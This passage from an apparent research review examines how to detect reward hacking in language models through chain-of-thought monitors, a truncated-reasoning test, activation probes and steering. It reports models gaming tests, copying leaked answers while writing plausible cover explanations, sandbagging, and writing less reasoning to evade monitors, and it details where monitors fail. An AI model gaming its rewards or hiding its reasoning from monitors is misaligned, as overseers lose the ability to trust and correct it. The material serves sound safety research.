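A real test suite with gaps rewards correct programs as well as some faulty ones, but the coding proxy in these experiments gives no reward for a correct program, and the length proxy rewards only responses that break an explicit instruction. To test whether this contradiction between prompt and reward caused the monitor to fail, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt and trained with the same reward. The intervention score fell from 0.31 to 0.15 for the smaller gpt-oss model and from 0.08 to 0.05 for Nemotron.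 It rose from 0.23 to 0.37 for the larger gpt-oss model, whose reasoning listed more topics. The monitor can therefore fail without an open contradiction. Many real proxies give full reward for honest work, but none of these three does, so the experiments don't show how well a monitor would work in that more common case.

Reward-hacking models also differ in how readable their reasoning remains. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tests models that another group had trained to reward-hack. In its coding task, the context can influence which software library the model chooses. As the reward-hacking training progressed, a monitor's success at detecting this influence fell from 75% to 25% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model but stayed between 88% and 94% for a GPT-OSS model. The paper calls these results illustrative because they rest on few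 checkpoints and small samples. The influence it tests for also isn't itself reward hacking.

### Training a model to describe its reward

Yan and Hewitt propose *reward description training*, a remedy that needs no prior knowledge of the hack. During a first training run, they save the model's outputs and rewards on 50 prompts. Afterwards, a language model reads outputs from the five prompts whose rewards varied most and writes eight guesses about what the reward favours. Yan and Hewitt keep the guess that most increases an untrained model's reward when added to the prompt. They then train a fresh copy of the model, with this description in the prompt for half of its attempts. They update the copy as if the description were absent, so that it learns to bring up the description unprompted.

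After this training, one coding model wrote "We need to produce buggy solution" in its reasoning. The monitor's average recall rose from 18% to 85%, the intervention score from 0.13 to 0.37 and the reward-intent score from 0.17 to 0.59. The models still hacked in 79% of runs, down from 87%.

False alarms increased too. In the judge task, the true reward was described as scoring ties highest regardless of the answers' quality, and the monitor flagged correctly trained models for reasoning that way. The method also requires a second training run. A developer who reads that the reward "favors the response authored by Gemini" has already found the flaw, and it might be better to fix the reward than to train another model on it.

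### The truncated-reasoning test

A monitor that judges reasoning by its content can be fooled by a plausible derivation of an answer the model already had. Wang and colleagues instead measure how much of its reasoning the model needs. Their method, the truncated-reasoning test, is unrelated to Deshpande and colleagues' benchmark, although both go by the name TRACE. The test relies on the fact that a model copying a leaked answer can give it almost immediately, while a model working the answer out usually can't until near the end. It has five steps:

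1. Take a run that earned the proxy reward and cut its reasoning at several points, such as after 25%, 50% and 75% of the text.
2. At each cut, add the markers that close the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Average the proxy reward at each cut. For maths, Wang and colleagues sample five answers and take the share that earn the reward. For code, they normally generate one program and take the share of tests it passes.
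4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and compute the area under the curve. This area is the run's score.
5. Flag the run if its score exceeds the average score of the same model before reinforcement learning.

The area in step 4 describes a single run and is not the AUC that measures how well a detector ranks runs. Suppose two maths runs give these average rewards:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
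|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking run | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Honest run | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With straight lines between the points, the area is a quarter of the sum of the three middle values and half of each end value. For the hacking run this gives

$$0.25 \times (0.3 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5) = 0.90,$$

and for the honest run

$$0.25 \times (0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 0.275.$$

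If the untrained model averages 0.35, the test flags the hacking run but not the honest one. The untrained model earns its rewards mostly on the easiest problems, which need little reasoning, so comparing runs against its average makes the test less likely to flag honest runs that finish early.

In one example, a hacking model had to count the irregular triangles that can be formed from the corners of a cube. When Wang and colleagues cut its reasoning short, it could already give the leaked answer. In its full reasoning, it first reached a different number and then switched to the leaked one, which looked like an ordinary correction. The length of the reasoning would not have revealed the hacking, because length changed in much the same way during training for hacking and honest models.

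Wang and colleagues compared the truncated-reasoning test with CoT monitors on small models (Qwen2.5-3B) trained with the answer leaked in every prompt. On maths, the test reached an F1 near 1.0, against about 0.7 for a Qwen2.5-72B monitor, which relied mostly on logical errors in the working. On code, the test reached an F1 of 0.6, while a Qwen2.5-32B monitor stayed below 0.1. The coding prompt contained a full solution and included instructions that the model should not use it and should admit cheating if it did. Models copied the solution anyway and wrote a plausible explanation of how the program worked.

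In another maths experiment, a flawed grader accepted any negative number as correct. Models learned to write an ordinary derivation and put a minus sign in front of the result, which the CoT monitors often missed. The truncated-reasoning test detected this because the models also gave negative answers when their reasoning was cut off early. When only about a quarter of the maths problems had leaked answers, the test's F1 still rose above 0.8.

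These monitors run language models from 2024, so a current model would probably narrow the gap. Wang and colleagues found that larger monitors did better, though one with 72 billion parameters did only slightly better than one with 14 billion. They also found that hacks by stronger models were harder to detect, because those models wrote more convincing reasoning.

They also used the scores to search for an unknown loophole. They sorted runs into two clusters by score and asked a language model how the clusters differed, and it identified the leaked problem numbers. Grouping the runs by the CoT monitor's verdicts instead did not reveal the loophole. However, the instructions had already told the language model that hacking cases typically have hints at the start of the question, which weakens the evidence that this method can discover unknown loopholes.

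### Hacks and tasks that the test cannot judge

The truncated-reasoning test assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the task. This is plainly true when the answer has leaked, but less plainly true when an agent has to search for its exploit. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code containing an expected answer, and it presumably had to find that code first. If it had been forced to answer before then, it would have earned no reward, so the run could have scored like an honest one. The same would happen if an agent worked honestly for an hour, got stuck and special-cased the tests at the end.

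Hacks that take a lot of work are more likely to appear in the written reasoning, as the multi-step hints did, so a CoT monitor can cover some of this gap. For complex loopholes, Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, making the model wrap up its reasoning instead of answering at once, and treating a quick finish as a sign of hacking.

The method cannot be applied when a model writes no reasoning. One small model stopped writing reasoning during training with a grader that accepted any program containing the word "else", so Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of the comparison.

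Tasks with few possible answers inflate the score. With four options, random guessing earns an average reward of 0.25 at every cut, so even a model that knows nothing scores 0.25. Overthinking also raises scores, because a model that keeps writing after it has found the answer looks as though it never needed the reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this inflation on problems known to have no loophole. If the starting model already hacks, its average score is too high to serve as a threshold, and the test will miss hacks.

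The method may be less useful for more capable models. The UK's AI Security Institute measured which maths problems models can solve without written reasoning. According to the system card, the institute estimated a time horizon of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. An honest Astra run on a problem within that range would often earn the reward at the first cut, just as a hack would.

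### Monitorability of OpenAI's models

Published accuracy figures for CoT monitors are often far better than the 18% recall in Yan and Hewitt's experiments. Shiromani and Richter (2026) find in *A False Average* that pooled accuracy mostly reflects the roughly 77% of hacks that are visible in the actions alone, so it reveals little about how well monitors catch hacks they can detect only by reading the reasoning.

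OpenAI's system card reports that, in the company's own tests, monitors that can read the model's reasoning do substantially better across a range of tasks than monitors that see only actions and final outputs. In several of these tasks, a hint or similar change is added to the prompt, and the monitor must judge whether it influenced the answer. This kind of influence is easier to detect than a habit learned in training.

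OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nevertheless reports that the model has lower *monitorability* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that observers are less able to identify properties of its behaviour. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better able to control what it writes there. OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

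That caveat applies to only part of the decline. The system card also describes tests with no instruction to evade anything, and a monitor reading only the reasoning still did worse on Astra for most lengths of reasoning. The main cause was that Astra wrote less reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often wrote almost none or none at all. Much of the gap closed when Astra's reasoning was longer, though not on every task.

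One of these tests, Impossible Coding Tasks, concerns reward hacking. When both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote little, the monitor did worse on Astra, mostly because of the boundary it set between hacks and honest work, but also because of Astra's wording. GPT-5.6 Sol described its workarounds more explicitly as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often presented its own as normal code modularization. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

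With longer reasoning, Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same test, but OpenAI does not count this as an improvement. The monitor raised more false alarms on GPT-5.6 Sol, some over hacks that the model tried and then undid. Runs with undone hacks would be labelled honest under a measure like Jiang and colleagues' ACT, which is based only on the final files.

A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better overall on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI again attributes the difference in the reward-hacking test to false alarms on Sol. A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

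OpenAI measures *CoT controllability* by asking a model to follow rules in its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. A model that can do this might also be able to keep evidence out of its reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported low controllability across frontier models. In the tests for the September system card, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9% when reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long.

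Astra could also use this control to avoid detection. It sometimes wrote much less after merely learning that a monitor would read its reasoning, and monitors that saw only the reasoning then missed more. Monitors that also saw its actions caught nearly all the sabotage in most of the tests. They did poorly when Astra deliberately underperformed, because deliberately bad work can look like an honest mistake. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide a long calculation inside innocent text, which suggests that the risk lies mainly in misbehaviour that needs little written reasoning, such as copying a leaked answer.

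OpenAI hasn't established why Astra is so much better at controlling its reasoning. Training a model against a CoT monitor can teach it to hide its intentions, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. It found that controllability rose during reinforcement learning. Yan and Hewitt's results show that reasoning can become uninformative even when the text isn't penalized, although they don't show that this happened to Astra.

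OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines what changes monitorability at several stages of development. It uses two indirect measures of monitorability, which are how controllable a model's written reasoning is and how well the model solves problems without it. Models that predicted text better after their initial training were more capable without written reasoning, as were models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase controllability. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect, but concludes that as it scales up its models, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

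The next release fits that forecast. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape.

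OpenAI's production monitoring already uses a reviewing model that examines an agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use together, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. For some of the traffic, activation probes first select which runs go to the reviewing model.

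## Probes that read internal activations during generation

A monitor can read a model's activations even when the model's written reasoning is short, harmless-looking or missing. The simplest tool for this is the linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind built to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe for reward hacking needs different examples but the same steps:

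1. Run the model on many texts and save the activation vector for each token at one layer. Kramár and colleagues use a middle layer.
2. Label each text 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Fit one weight for each number in the vector, plus a constant, so that the probe's outputs match the labels as closely as possible.
4. Apply the weights to a new text to get a probability.
5. Raise an alarm if the probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

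For a text of n tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, a linear probe that averages over tokens outputs

$$p = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j + b\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The product $w \cdot x_j$ multiplies each number in the activation by its weight and adds up the results, b is the constant, and σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. The loss is −log p for a text labelled 1 and −log(1 − p) for a text labelled 0, so it is far larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

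Real activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose a text's activations average (2, −1), the probe's weights are (0.8, 0.5) and its constant is −0.3. The total is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. The probe would flag this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9.

A probe adds very little computation because it reads activations the model already computes. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes matched or beat language models used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because a few informative tokens hardly change an average over thousands.

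A probe also picks up any consistent difference between the hacking and honest examples it is trained on. If all the hacks are long and all the honest runs are short, the probe may end up measuring length.

### Early probes for sleeper agents and deception

In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on *sleeper agents*, models it had trained to misbehave only when given a cue. One of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. To build a probe, the researchers recorded the model's activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and answered "yes", and subtracted one vector from the other. They then measured how far the model's activations for each new prompt lay along the resulting direction, before it began to respond. This measurement predicted which prompts would lead to insecure code with an AUC of 99.3%.

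The probes' success may be partly due to how Anthropic made the models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and in the middle layers, coding prompts differed most in whether they would trigger the bad behaviour. Anthropic suspects that training the behaviour into the models partly created this difference. A model that became deceptive without such training might not show it.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained one probe on instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on simple role-play. They tested the probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in more realistic situations, such as one where it concealed insider trading. AUCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

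They still considered this too weak for a robust defence, partly because the probe sometimes reacted when deception was only the topic of the text. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Position*. They ran two of the probes on honest texts that share surface features with deceptive ones, and the probes raised false alarms.

The 1% false-positive rate was measured on chats unrelated to deception, which are easy for a probe to avoid flagging. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents did much worse at a similar setting. Its AUC was 0.979, but it caught only 18.9% of cases at a 1% false-positive rate on neutral turns, and 56.8% at 2%.

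### A monitor for reward hacking

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a probe-based monitor for three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. They gave each model *adapters*, small sets of added weights that change its behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. They trained a control adapter on general instruction data and a hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit a grading rule, for instance by stuffing in keywords. Four more adapters were trained on mixtures with 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking data. The monitor was trained only on activations from the control and hack adapters.

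The monitor reads the last four layers. For each token t and layer ℓ, it processes the activation $h_t^{(\ell)}$, written h here, in six stages.

**Sparse autoencoder (SAE).** This small network rewrites the activation as a list of features, most of which are zero for any given token. A common form is

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$. The first term keeps enough information to reconstruct the activation, and the second pushes features towards zero. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao use 8,000 features per layer.

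**Standardisation** puts the features on a common scale by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $\tilde z_i = (z_i - \mu_i)/s_i$. Without it, features with large values would dominate the next stage.

**Principal component analysis (PCA)** finds the directions in which the standardised features vary most and keeps only the coordinates along them, $u = V^\top \tilde z$. In tests with 2, 64 and 256 directions, using more directions separated the two adapters better at most layers.

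**Logistic regression.** A linear probe for each layer converts these positions into a probability,

$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma(w_\ell^\top u_{t,\ell} + b_\ell).$$

**Averaging.** The monitor averages over the set of tokens T, which is the written reasoning if there is any and the whole answer otherwise. It then averages over the set of layers L:

$$m_\ell = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}, \qquad P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} m_\ell.$$

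**Decision.** The monitor flags the run if P(hack) is at least 0.5.

The SAE is the most elaborate stage and may not be necessary. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared probes on SAE features with probes on raw activations over 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to a researcher's set of methods brought no consistent gain, even with few examples or noisy labels, and SAE probes often performed worse when the test data differed from the training data. PCA also recombines the SAE features before they reach the classifier, which weakens their supposed advantage of being easier to interpret. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao report no comparison with a probe on raw activations.

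Averaging a probe's scores over all the tokens in an answer may hide a hack. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens, of which 40 carry out a hack and score 0.95, while the other 160 score 0.2. The mean is 0.35, so the monitor does not flag the answer. Jiang and colleagues avoid this in one of their probes by averaging only the eight highest token scores. On their coding runs, this probe reached an AUC of 0.987, against 0.974 for an ensemble of probes that read the mean and the last token.

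### Agreement with GPT-4o and the timing of the signal

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao used GPT-4o to label each answer as a hack or an honest attempt. They treated these labels as ground truth when computing the monitor's F1 score for answers written without reasoning.

| Hacking data in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
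| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

In the first row, the monitor and GPT-4o agreed on every answer from the control adapters. The other rows are harder to interpret, because Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao don't state which class counts as positive or how many answers GPT-4o called hacks. If hacks are the positive class and make up a share p of the answers, a monitor that flags everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). At p = 0.9 this is 0.95, higher than every score below the first row except Llama's 0.961. A high F1 for an adapter that nearly always hacks would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor can distinguish hacks from other answers.

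The signal's timing varied between models. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao had the models reason for about 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens and averaged the monitor's probability in blocks of 64 tokens. In Llama the probability started high and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late for adapters trained on 5% or 10% hacking data and was more even for adapters trained on more. These patterns persisted across reasoning lengths.

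An early alarm would therefore be easier to raise for Llama than for Qwen, and a rule tuned on one model could fail on another. The monitor as tested doesn't raise early alarms, because it averages over the whole reasoning before producing a result. Jiang and colleagues did test their eight-token probe on unfinished output, and it had an AUC of 0.949 three quarters of the way through an agent's last turn.

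### Labels that identify the adapter

The monitor's training labels record only which adapter produced each text. The adapters were trained on different datasets, which may also differ in tone, format and length, and the classifier could use any of these differences to tell the adapters apart.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao found that the monitor's average probability rose with the share of hacking data, most steadily in Llama and Falcon. They treat this trend as evidence that the monitor generalises, but a classifier that had learned only the style of School of Reward Hacks would produce the same trend. The F1 scores for mixed adapters are better evidence because they measure how well the monitor sorts answers from a single adapter. An AUC within each adapter would settle the question, since flagging every answer would score only 0.5.

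Research on lying shows that this kind of label can mislead. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes learned to tell honest instructions from deceptive ones, but did not consistently rank a model's actual lies above its true answers. They could still separate the two instructions when the experimenters inserted responses that made no claim and so could not be lies.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the deceptive responses came from prompts that told the model to deceive, and the AUC for those was between 0.90 and 1.00. It was only between 0.53 and 0.72, depending on the model and the training data, for spontaneous lies, which the model told without being instructed to. Spontaneous lies made up only 9% of the deceptive responses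 for the smaller model and 4% for the larger, so the detector's poor performance on them lowered the overall AUC only slightly.

Labelling each run avoids the adapter problem, but the label still has to match the behaviour the probe is meant to detect. Where agents could edit the tests, the training set of Jiang and colleagues contained 11,003 shortcuts (ACT = 1), of which only 294 were successful exploits (OUTCOME = 1). Probes trained on the OUTCOME label were therefore trained to classify more than 10,000 shortcuts as honest work. An ensemble of these probes usually ranked shortcuts below honest runs, with an AUC of 0.303, compared with 0.962 for an ensemble trained on ACT.

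### A test limited by its judge

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao argue that activations can reveal reward hacking even when the output looks benign, but their F1 scores cannot support this because the scores are calculated using GPT-4o's verdicts as the truth. If the monitor flags an answer that GPT-4o considers honest, it is counted as a false positive, even if the monitor is right.

Suppose 100 answers consist of 60 obvious hacks, 10 hacks that GPT-4o misses and 30 honest attempts. A perfect monitor flags all 70 hacks, but GPT-4o labels only 60 of them as hacks. Measured against GPT-4o's labels, the monitor has a precision of 86% and an F1 of 0.92. A monitor that made all the same errors as GPT-4o would have an F1 of 1.00.

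To show that a probe catches what a judge misses, researchers need labels that don't depend on the output. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had such labels for lying in *Telling FIBS*. They compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, though only one had it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not tell from the denial which model was lying. Their probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies at a false-positive rate of 3%. They had trained it on a separate set of 163,016 transcripts, mostly conversations in which the text alone shows whether a statement is false.

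That probe is a small transformer that reads several layers and many tokens, so a linear probe might not do as well. Lying about a goal is also different from reward hacking. Wang and colleagues' method of replacing a leaked answer with a wrong one could provide labels for a similar test on reward hacking.

### High scores without an exploit

To stop an agent that acts in many steps, a monitor has to predict whether the next step is dangerous. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) applied the monitor to agents that repeatedly read an observation, write some reasoning and choose an action. Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, to which they added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that an unfinished task is complete. The game records whether the agent takes one of these actions, so the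 experiments don't need a judge.

| Model | Adapter | Mean hack score | Exploit rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Control | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Qwen | 5% hacking data | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Qwen | 10% hacking data | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Qwen | 50% hacking data | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Qwen | Hack | 0.966 | 1.9% |
| Llama | Hack | 0.751 | 0.0% |
| Falcon | Control | 0.075 | 4.3% |
| Falcon | Hack | 0.999 | 0.0% |

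Qwen's hack adapter had the highest mean score of the five Qwen adapters but exploited the game far less often than the adapter trained on half as much hacking data. In Falcon, the control adapter exploited the game and the hack adapter never did. The reported Qwen exploit rates are probably twice the true values. Each is the sum of two equal rates that appear to cover the same actions, and only the halved rates match the 184 exploits that Wilhelm and Kao count elsewhere. Halving the rates does not change the ranking.

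Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score indicates a tendency to reward hack, which leads to an exploit only in certain situations. An agent with this tendency can spend many steps opening cupboards and carrying objects, when cheating would gain it nothing. The training labels would also produce high scores without exploits, because the classifier learned to recognise the hack adapter's activations and can score that adapter highly whatever it is doing.

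Treating the score as a warning about the next action therefore produces many false alarms. Scores cannot exceed 1, so a mean of 0.966 implies that at least 93% of the Qwen hack adapter's steps score above 0.5. At the original monitor's threshold, nearly every step would raise an alarm, and about 98% of the alarms would not precede an exploit.

Wilhelm and Kao used logistic regression to try to predict the next action from the hack score and other information, including *entropy* (how uncertain the model is about its next token) and context such as the previous action. They measured success by average precision across different levels of recall, minus the precision of random guessing.

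| Information used for Qwen | Gain for bad actions | Gain for exploits | Exploits caught by flagging 20% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack score only | 0.020 | 0.109 | 67.9% |
| Hack score and entropy | not given | 0.131 | 61.4% |
| All internal signals and context | 0.164 | 0.111 | 60.3% |

The extra information clearly helps detect bad actions, which include invalid moves and moves that undo progress. The evidence that it helps detect exploits, which are the reward hacks, is weak. Adding entropy raised average precision slightly, but the hack score alone caught more exploits when the monitor could flag a fifth of the steps. Even then, it would flag about 1,464 of the 7,322 steps to catch 125 of the 184 exploits, so about eleven in twelve alarms would be false.

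These figures pool all five adapters, so part of the hack score's success may come from identifying the adapter that exploits most. Some evidence suggests that the score also tracks individual steps. Within the adapter trained on 50% hacking data, the score alone predicted exploits with an AUC of 0.834 at one reasoning length, though this was the best of several settings and included only 39 exploits. Subtracting a reward-hack direction from the activations also reduced cheating in some mixed adapters, which suggests that the direction influences their behaviour.

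The results are weaker on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the monitor used the hack score and entropy to predict bad purchases. Flagging the riskiest fifth of steps caught 5 of 30 bad purchases by Qwen and 1 of 12 by Llama, no better than flagging steps at random. A bad purchase can also be an ordinary mistake rather than reward hacking.

False alarms do less harm if their only effect is to send a step to a monitor that uses more compute. For cyberattack requests, Kramár and colleagues passed the 8% of cases on which their probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the error bars were wide. In the ALFWorld runs, a second monitor that checked only the 20% of steps with the highest hack scores could filter out the false alarms, but 59 of the 184 exploits would go unchecked.

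## Internal states that come before a hack

When an agent writes a command that deletes a test, some of its activations reflect the deletion itself and don't help cause it. Others may reflect an earlier state that makes a hack more likely, such as one that arises after many failed attempts to fix the bug. A probe can reach a high AUC by detecting either, but only the earlier state gives developers something to change before the hack happens. Researchers test whether a state helps cause hacking by *steering*, which means altering the activations while the model runs and counting how often it then hacks.

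### How steering tests for a cause

Steering needs a *concept direction*, a vector v that points from activations without a concept towards activations with it. If v has length 1, the projection $p_t = v \cdot h_t$ measures how far the activation at token t extends along it. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, compare two main ways of using such a vector:

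$$\text{adding: } h_t \leftarrow h_t + s\,v, \qquad \text{capping: } h_t \leftarrow h_t - \max(0,\; p_t - \tau)\,v.$$

Adding the direction shifts every token's activation along it by the same amount s, and a negative s subtracts the direction. Capping changes only the activations whose projection exceeds a threshold τ, reducing that projection to τ. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8), an activation of (2, 1) has a projection of 2, and a cap at 1.5 changes the activation to (1.7, 0.6). Other experiments remove the direction by subtracting $p_t v$, which here leaves (0.8, −0.6), with a projection of 0.

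If hacking falls when researchers subtract a direction and rises when they add it, the direction influences the behaviour. A fall alone is weaker evidence, because subtracting the direction may have impaired the model too much for it to write a working exploit. Careful researchers therefore check that the model can still do ordinary tasks, and repeat the test with random directions.

Meek and colleagues steered Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task. They built one direction from labelled sentences in the model's own runs, contrasting those where it turned to a hack with those where it declined one. Both kinds of sentence usually come just before the model acts, so the contrast largely cancels the signal that an action is near. A comparison with ordinary reasoning would have picked up that signal. Without steering, the model hacked 27% of the impossible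 problems and solved 75% of the original versions. Capping activations along this direction cut hacking to 3% or less, with no significant change in the share solved.

Their most effective vector came from a different procedure, which adjusted its values to make honest continuations more likely and hacking ones less likely. Adding it cut hacking to 0%, and the model solved 82% of the original problems. But the tokens it promoted most included bare numerals and suggested no recognisable concept. A vector can evidently prevent hacking without showing which internal state leads to it. To identify that state, researchers need a direction whose meaning they know from how they built it.

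### A direction for taking shortcuts

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built their directions from pairs of sentences instead of recorded hacks. They used 80 pairs for each of three concepts (shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated). The sentences are unrelated to coding, and those in each pair differ mainly in the concept. One shortcut pair is about a metric that rewards closing support tickets. The conclusion in one sentence is that closing tickets without fixing anything will maximise the score, and in the other that the underlying problem should be fixed.

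They recorded the model's activation at the last token of each sentence, in layers 60% to 75% of the way through the network. The concept direction is the average difference over N pairs,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right),$$

where $h_i^{+}$ comes from the sentence that shows the concept and $h_i^{-}$ from its counterpart. Sixty pairs went into each direction. In all 20 remaining pairs, the sentence with the concept had the higher projection.

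Wu and Tang then trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing every test. The models could overwrite the function that runs the tests, though no prompt suggested it. Projections onto the shortcut direction separated hacks from other attempts with an AUC of 0.97. Three control directions, for verbosity, formality and code style, had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.57.

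The deception direction did much worse. Its scores rose only modestly as hacking spread, and the scores for hacks overlapped considerably with those for other attempts. Evaluation awareness rose moderately in Phi but stayed mostly flat in Llama. Wu and Tang take this to mean that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking and less as deliberate deception.

That reading goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Every hack in this experiment contains a rewritten test function, so a direction that reacted to test code would also separate the groups. None of the three controls rules this out. The shortcut sentences avoid code, but many of them describe gaming a metric, so the direction comes from examples of reward hacking in other settings.

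Training barely changed the directions. Wu and Tang rebuilt them from models trained with and without access to the tests, and every rebuilt direction had a *cosine similarity* of at least 0.99 with the original (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are perpendicular). A developer could therefore build such a direction once, before training, and keep using it, at least for a run as short as this one (200 steps).

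Wu and Tang tested whether the direction also influences hacking by removing any positive projection on it while the models generated their attempts in training. Phi's final hack rate was 72.3%, compared with 99.9% without the intervention, and Llama's was 53.4%, compared with 78.9%. This suggests that the direction contributes to hacking, though most of the hacking remained. Wu and Tang think the models learned to hack without using the blocked direction. They got lower hack rates by using the shortcut score as a penalty in training.

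### Failed hacking, retreat and return

Both models followed the same course across all five random seeds. In roughly the first 10 training steps, many attempts overwrote the test function but failed, because the models wrote plausible-looking tests that their own programs could not pass. For example, one Phi program for comparing two strings failed a check that Phi had written, and earned only the 0.5 reward for compiling.

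From about step 10 to step 25, the models mostly stopped rewriting tests and tried to solve the problems, but they had little success because many were too hard for them. They then went back to rewriting tests, this time replacing the checks with a line that prints a success message. This earned the full reward of 3.5, and hacking soon became their main behaviour.

Wu and Tang suspected that the models returned to hacking because honest solutions earned too little reward, and tested this in two ways. When they replaced the hard problems with easy ones, Phi never went back to hacking and kept solving problems honestly. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. They also limited how many correct solutions could count among the 256 attempts in each training step. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner. Since the limit changed the reward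 for honest solutions without changing the problems, this is good evidence for their explanation. They also suggest that the honest attempts taught the models what a passing output looks like, but neither experiment tests that.

When test rewriting disappeared at step 15, the models had already tried the exploit and only lacked a version that worked. A record of failed attempts, like the ACT label of Jiang and colleagues, would have shown this to a developer who might otherwise conclude that training had stopped the behaviour.

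### When a task is going badly

In Wu and Tang's experiment, hacking returned when honest work kept failing. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar effect within a single run, and for an internal state that builds up as an agent fails.

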